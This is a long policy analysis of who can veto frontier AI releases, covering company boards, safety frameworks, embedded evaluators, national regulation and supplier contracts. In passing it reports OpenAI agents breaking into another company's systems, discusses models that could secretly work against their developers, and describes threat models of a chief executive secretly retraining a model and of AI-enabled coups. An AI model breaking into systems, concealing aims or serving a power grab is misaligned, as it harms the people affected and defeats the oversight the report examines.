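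The effective count is the same in every row, so it can't be used to rank these companies. The number of people who must agree is more informative. Zuckerberg could decide alone to misuse Meta's best model, and anyone else who wanted to misuse it would need to convince only him. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a person with the same aim would need the support of several directors if the matter reached the board, and at least some of them would have been chosen by the Foundation or the trust rather than by the chief executive.

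That condition matters in the earlier example of a chief executive who secretly retrains the company's best model to serve himself and uses it only inside the company. His order involves no release, share transfer or charter amendment. At Anthropic, neither the trust nor the founders' company has a right to approve such an order. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could have Pichai dismissed for it, but only afterwards. Zuckerberg and Musk would be giving the order at companies whose directors they can probably choose.

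OpenAI's committee has the best claim to a say before the retraining, because its remit covers model development as well as deployment. But the chief executive would first have to treat the retraining as a safety matter and tell the committee about it. If he didn't, its members could object only after someone else told them.

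## Safety policies, outside evaluators and staff

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks also assign the work of testing, advising and approving. Company charters rarely specify this, so a framework could determine whether a board must approve each release or can only step in to stop one.

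### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model's biological, chemical and cyber abilities and its ability to speed up AI research. They send the results to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes "all final decisions". The board "may reverse a decision", and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports.

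The advisory group is not a veto player. The chief executive or the designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive can also rewrite the rules after hearing the group's advice.

The board has more power, but a release goes ahead unless the board acts. That was also true of the December 2023 version, which let the board overrule executives who had judged a model safe, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had "the authority to delay a release". None of these documents requires the committee's approval. Because OpenAI's memorandum with California is later and more binding, the earlier documents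 don't establish whether the committee now has an approval right, but they show that OpenAI was used to working without one.

OpenAI's newer documents are no firmer. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company makes deployment decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. Those decisions "may be reviewed with" the advisory group and "overseen by" the committee. The word "may" leaves open whether either body sees a particular model in time.

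The strictest rule in the Preparedness Framework applies to models with "Critical" abilities, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it can end the halt by specifying the safeguards in its own document. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. The rewrite broke no promise, because OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it would probably update the framework before any model reached that level.

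### Safety teams and the people they report to

A safety team usually reports, directly or through a manager, to the person whose decision it would have to block. Even if a policy requires the team's consent, that person can replace its head, change its duties or close it down. The team's veto is then nominal because the team isn't independent of that person.

In December 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams: one for current products, Preparedness for unreleased models, and Superalignment for far more powerful future systems. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, according to Carrier Management (2024). In August 2026 it dissolved Preparedness and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). (That entry is an AI-written summary of press reports, so its details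 may be unreliable.) There is no sign that OpenAI's managers needed anyone else's consent for either change, though the company may have had good reasons for both, and other teams may do the work just as well.

If an advisory group's members serve for one year, a chief executive can wait for a stubborn member's term to end and appoint somebody else, rather than dismiss the member.

Such a group still has some influence. OpenAI's framework requires a record of the group's decisions and lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. A chief executive who releases a model against the group's advice therefore leaves evidence that staff, a court or the board might later see.

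Google DeepMind and Meta have comparable frameworks. In the versions published in early 2025, Google's left approval of the plan for a dangerous model to internal councils, and Meta's left the decision to senior executives. Neither framework adds a veto player to the effective count, because Google's management can change who sits on its councils and Zuckerberg can replace Meta's executives.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

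Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, but OpenAI must announce any use of it and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

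Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

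The post's other reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, said that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their purpose. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

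Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked losing the pledge but on balance preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep.

These arguments are serious, but the count of veto players depends on who else had to agree. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board could therefore withdraw the pledge without the trustees' consent, so the pledge was a statement of how the board intended to use its own power and never added a veto player.

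#### What version 3 gives the trust

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models. One provision comes close to a new veto by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the report if Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

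In that situation, the formal count for a release at Anthropic may rise from one veto player to two, the board and the trust. This depends on whether the company must wait for the report before it releases the model, and a report that appears every few months could easily come after the release. Anthropic also decides whether its reasoning relies on a comparison with rivals, so it might avoid the requirement by giving another reason. If the board can still change the policy alone, it can remove the requirement. The trust's veto is therefore nominal, and the effective count stays at one.

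Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Their suggestion implies that version 3.0 has no such general rule. If so, trust-appointed directors need a majority of the board to stop a launch.

Anthropic is free to rewrite the policy, and has also used that freedom to give the trust more power. Anthropic's (2026) online change log lists four versions between February and May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 entitled the trust to regular briefings, let it request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and required its approval of the reviewers. The trust thus gained a veto over who reviews Anthropic's reports, and better information for its decisions about directors.

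### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. Outside testers had worked with both companies for years, but usually on a finished or nearly finished model. An evaluator working inside the company can follow a model through training and learn how managers decide what to do with it.

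Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on the work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from a damaging finding than a charity would.

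Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't suppress its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

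Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report. It has no veto over Anthropic's model, and it needs the company's approval to publish its report.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Their assignments, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

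- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and can't publish results about models that only employees use.
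- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI is giving the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

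Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises largely match those the assessors have published. OpenAI replied to the broader criticism by pointing out that no standards exist yet. It also told NPR, the American public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, Boise State Public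 Radio reported.

No published term lets an evaluator at either company stop a training run or a release, so evaluators add nothing to the formal count of veto players. They matter for the test of timely information, because a board or committee with a veto may learn from them what managers have missed or left out.

Even that contribution depends on what they examine. In the earlier example, a chief executive secretly retrains a model to serve himself. METR's team at Anthropic might discover this if it can see the retraining records. OpenAI's assessors are less likely to, because most of their work concerns models that disobey the company, and this one would be obeying its chief executive. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

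### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on 25 September, said the organisation would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run it. They hadn't decided whether it would assess models itself.

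SAFA was then still a plan, with no announced power to refuse a release. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body in July and compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. That authority can expel a firm, and US law generally bars non-members from dealing with the public as brokers. An AI body with voluntary membership would lack this leverage, since a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. Meta might never join, because Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

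A contract could give SAFA a veto without a new law if each member agreed not to release a model that failed SAFA's tests. The agreement would have to keep binding a member that resigned for long enough to cover the release in dispute. SAFA would also need money that its founders couldn't withdraw and a governing board that they couldn't replace in response to an unwelcome decision.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can bind

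Meta lets an outside body, the Oversight Board, make binding rulings on whether particular posts should stay on its platforms, but not on decisions about AI models. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), set out what a similar body for AI would need.

They want some of its decisions to bind the company, and they want the company to respond publicly to the rest of its recommendations. Its funding should be irrevocable. It should control its own membership, and members should serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. It should publish its reasons and apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience.

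Most of these conditions correspond to the counting procedure's tests of binding force and independence. The demand for outside standards addresses the weakness in Anthropic's pledge, which was that the company could repeal its own rule. None of the published arrangements for evaluators meets all the conditions. METR comes closest on publication, but Anthropic chose it, and its findings don't bind the company.

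The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos, who have an interest in presenting this record favorably, call the board "a work in progress".

Meta's acceptance of the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts is weak evidence that a developer would let a similar body block a model release. A company gives up little by accepting a ruling on one post, but it could lose billions of dollars and its lead over rivals if a release were blocked. The board also has no authority over Meta's models, so a release at Meta still has only one effective veto player.

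### Staff who can refuse

Employees have no formal veto over a model, but as long as the company can't easily replace them, they have the bargaining power that Belfield described. They can also use it against a board's decision, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated.

Staff can also inform the people who do have vetoes. Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels for reporting suspected breaches of their safety policies, and Anthropic's staff can report anonymously. In the secret retraining case, an engineer who noticed something odd could tell a director. Fear of losing their jobs may discourage staff from reporting. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three safety researchers for sharing information inappropriately during work with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, their colleagues may now be more cautious.

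*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, resign or warn others. AI systems that could do their work would make that cooperation unnecessary. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person, or if a few people control abilities that nobody else has. A well-designed model might refuse an illegal order, but someone who controls its training could train it to obey.

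A secret retraining is more likely to be reported if more engineers work on it. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is then 64% with 20 engineers, 23% with five and 5% with one. A careful chief executive would choose loyal engineers, which would lower all these figures, while engineers who discuss their doubts with one another might raise them.

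It is hard to tell how close developers are to replacing their researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Boise State Public Radio reported that developments like these have made some researchers worry that AI will soon build more powerful AI without people.

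These are the companies' own measurements, and both benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of who decided what the code should do. Neither company has published how many employees could leave before the work had to stop, which is the figure that would matter most here.

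Outsiders who relied on AI for a similar job were less impressed. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. They had only six days on site and so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they reported that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A developer that replaced its objectors with such systems in August would probably have made more mistakes as a result, though better models could soon reduce the number.

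Employees' ability to refuse may stop being a check sooner for some decisions than for others. A large training run still needs many specialists, but a small team can alter an existing model, and AI could make that team smaller by doing only the jobs of the people who would refuse. This wouldn't change any developer's effective count, which never included employees, but a chief executive who is the only veto player would have fewer people to persuade.

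## Laws and official orders

Even a chief executive who is the only veto player inside his company may need a government's permission. Governments can require a developer to get approval before it acts, order it to stop, punish it afterwards, or make it disclose what it is doing. Only requiring prior approval creates a veto player in the strict sense, because under the other three the developer can release a model if officials do nothing.

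An order to stop can work like a veto if officials learn of a decision early, can act before it does harm, and can keep the order in force until they are satisfied. It suits models that run on the developer's own computers, which the developer can switch off, but it comes too late for weights that anyone has already downloaded. After the order, a model that would have stayed in service unless officials acted stays out of service unless they agree to its return. Officials who had no veto over the launch therefore gain one over the return.

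A fine imposed afterward makes a bad decision more expensive but does not prevent it, and disclosure helps only if someone who reads it can act on it.

The table sorts the main rules at the start of December 2026. The last column is this report's own judgement.

| Rule | What officials can do | When | Veto over a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | Refuse to register a public service | Before launch | Yes, in practice |
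| EU AI Act | Test a model, have it restricted or withdrawn, fine its developer | Mostly after launch | No, but a withdrawal could work like one |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Demand safety frameworks and incident reports, seek penalties | Before and after launch | No |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Ask to test a model | Before launch | Not on paper |
| US export controls | Demand a licence for foreigners' access | At any time | Yes, once they apply |
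| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Ask companies to keep their promises | At any time | No |

### Europe, China and the American states

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, test the models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain security, according to Business Standard's summary. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

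The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

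Few companies that want to keep selling in Europe would refuse such a request. But an evaluation takes time, and the model can stay on sale until the Commission acts. The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to make a frontier developer withdraw a model in the first four months. That power also covers only models on the EU market, so it may never apply to a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

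China comes closer to a veto in the strict sense. Article 17 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, officials test the model and the company waits for them to accept it. The tests deal largely with political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in other ways. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, or use it to help build the next one, without this approval.

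California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely on disclosure and penalties. Neither requires a developer to get an official's consent to a release, and nor do the commitments OpenAI made to two attorneys general. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Illinois's SB 315, like any other state measure, adds a veto player only if it makes the developer wait for somebody's agreement.

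SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, and it protects certain employees who report such dangers. These rules might expose the chief executive in the earlier example, who secretly retrains a model to serve himself. But the summaries can only cover risks that the company has assessed, and he would be very unlikely to order an assessment of his own plan.

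Disclosures can also describe a company's decisions poorly. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a developer may submit one document to comply with the law and keep another "for real".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Amodei said in February that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry. Anthropic kept its terms. The Pentagon applied the label in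 March, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*.

The administration has defended the label in federal court, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article sharply critical of the president from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The article adds that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic. Google signed in April, on terms that reportedly gave it no veto over lawful operations.

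Anthropic therefore had a real veto over two uses of its own model and was penalized for using it, though the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act went further than the label. A government that can refuse a release is an additional veto player, but if it can compel a company to supply a model on the government's terms, the company stops being a veto player because its consent is no longer needed.

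The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that opposes government approval of models, argued that the dispute would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. With that power, officials who want a company to change its terms for the army could delay an unrelated product.

### From voluntary tests to a licence

The White House considered a veto over model releases in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to the campaign group Encode, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". On 2 June, Trump signed a milder executive order, which asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before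 release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed a licence requirement on a single company, Anthropic. His letter arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the copy Bloomberg News saw did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

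Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from cybersecurity work. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases.

Before the letter, the Commerce Department had never claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a lawyers' analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department demand a licence when goods might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

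On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

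For those eighteen days the government was a veto player over access to both models. The order was binding, and Anthropic could not dismiss the officials who issued it. The order came after the launch and so did not prevent it, but Anthropic needed the government's consent to restore foreign access. The government also used its position to obtain promises about models that did not yet exist.

The order applied even inside the company, because it covered foreign employees. But it still allowed American employees to use the models, so it would not have stopped a chief executive from retraining one with a small team of US citizens.

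#### Voluntary for whom?

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. The company said it was acting at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

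No published rule required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress thinks Anthropic's treatment had shown other developers what might happen if they refused, and it calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI may also have thought a gradual launch was sensible, and one postponed release isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. The administration reportedly completed its framework for these tests in early August but declined to publish it. Until the framework is public, the formal count of veto players for a public release at a US developer such as Anthropic is best given as "one or two", because it is unclear whether the company may go ahead after officials object.

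The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September gave the government no right to refuse a model. Trump and six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report in Scripps News, describes the accord as a commitment to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The committees might add checks inside the companies if shareholders and chief executives couldn't replace their members.

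### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic objected to the June order but said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory tests to replace the voluntary ones.

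On 30 November, in an essay that also announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. The fullest summary is in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
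- Government agencies, or outside testers with a licence, would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
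- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability if safety had not improved to match.

Such a law would give the government a veto over all three kinds of decision in the count. The waiting period only delays the use of one model to build the next, but a qualified agency could extend it. If the agency could extend it without limit, it would have a veto over that use. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself, and can end the trial at any time.

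Amodei gives no figures for the levels of ability at which a model would need consent, so whoever sets them will decide which models the vetoes cover. The duty to assess risks applies to *new* frontier models. A chief executive who secretly retrains an existing model could claim that it isn't new and so escapes the vetoes, unless the law covers alterations that leave a model's abilities unchanged.

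A law can also make testing mandatory without giving the tester a veto. One framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed would require every frontier developer to submit its model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. But the centre couldn't block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed centre would hold up developers only under a rule that required its approval.

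The think tank Third Way wants an independent evaluation to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release, and it wants any block on release to be time-limited and reversible. If a block expires unless officials renew it, they must keep justifying it, but a distracted agency could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing.

OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability partly by how well it predicts the next word of a text.

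The number of veto players depends on who decides whether a limit can be raised. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposed limits would rest on an agreement among developers, with no specific role for governments. Nobody has the job of checking compliance, and OpenAI doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Each developer would hold a veto over its rivals if raising a limit required every developer's consent, but the agreement would add no veto players if each could decide for itself that its safeguards were adequate.

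Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar told Amodei that he and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban gives no official a veto, but lifting it would take a new law, which is much harder to get than one agency's approval. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass, which concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. They target China's developers and would not create a veto over American models.

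### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that when rules are made for companies with armies of lawyers, those companies write the rules and shut others out. His comments appear in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news article reposted by Freedom Bunker. An established developer can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, while a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. The company asking for the rules also has an obvious interest in them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning firms controlling their own regulator.

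Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier companies. A small company that builds products on existing models would need no approval, and one training a model well below the frontier would be free to catch up. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they follow the rules, and states to be free to go further than federal law. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

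That answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for the few that hope to reach the frontier. Those few would pay the full cost of approval just as they began to threaten the leading developers, and the officials judging them would probably have learned from those developers what a safe model looks like. Publicly funded government testers would reduce the cost. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks they might also be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

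Another complaint is that reviews would take too long. The Center for Data Innovation points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review of that length would outlast several generations of AI models. The comparison suggests that an AI regulator should have a fixed timetable and a large staff, but it doesn't show that a review couldn't be done in weeks or months.

American law also limits the options. Mark and Scher's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how a licensing scheme for models would fare in court. It concludes that the First Amendment may give models' algorithms or outputs some protection as speech, without ruling out regulation, and that an agency would need legal authority for its actions. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), by the legal research group LawAI, argues that the executive should not normally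 create a comprehensive licensing programme on its own. The June order was narrower, but it relied on powers that Congress had granted for exports.

### Whose veto would it be?

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a great deal about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would control the switch. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. If the law required a licence from the Commerce Department and a test by an agency inside it, the two would still count as one veto player, because the president could overcome a refusal by either.

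A president who controls the regulator would be a veto player independent of the company. A founder who controls his board can't dismiss the president, so a release that once needed only the founder's agreement would also need the president's. The regulator would add no check when both wanted the same release, and the president could approve a dangerous model because it was useful to him. But even a regulator under one head of government adds a check on the company, as long as officials can only block releases.

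If a president can also order a developer to supply a model for a use it has refused, the decision about that use moves from the developer to him, and an agency he controls will not block him. He may not need that formal power if he can delay the company's next release until it complies. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly demands changes to a model's political content as a condition of approval, or who delays one company while clearing a rival in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but a secret framework would make them hard to detect.

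Regulators outside the United States differ in how independent they are of national leaders. China's internet regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so its veto is independent of the companies but not of the country's leader. In the EU, the Commission's 27 members decide together, by majority if they can't agree. No national leader can dismiss the Commission, and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

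An American agency could come closer to the European arrangement if several commissioners with fixed terms had to approve a model. Congress has designed other agencies this way, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission although a statute protected their terms. The commissioners' independence would depend on whether the courts upheld such protection.

The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any order that restricts a model, and perhaps a power for Congress to override the order. Both would make it easier to lift an unjustified block, but they wouldn't help against a president who approves a dangerous model for his own government's use, because there would be no block to lift. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* addresses that case by proposing that Congress have a say over the government's major uses of AI,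 much as the Senate does over senior appointments. If AI takes over the work of soldiers and civil servants, congressional consent could replace part of the check they now provide.

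## Contracts with cloud, chip and capital suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, often from companies that also invest in them. A supplier might therefore be able to stop a model by refusing to run or fund it, even if no official opposes it.

A contract that required the supplier's approval before each release would make the supplier a veto player. More commonly, a supplier can suspend service only when the customer breaches the contract, for instance by not paying or by breaking the law. It then has no grounds to stop a model it dislikes if the customer has kept to the contract.

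A supplier with neither right can still bargain by threatening to raise prices, give scarce chips to another customer or withhold its next investment. Investors used this kind of pressure in 2023 when they wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI. The developer may give in, but it can also refuse and accept the consequences.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and was for years its main cloud supplier. The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which came closer to giving a supplier a right of approval than any other arrangement at a leading developer. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Under these procedures, if a model reached certain levels of capability, the board would review it before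 its first release or its use in other products.

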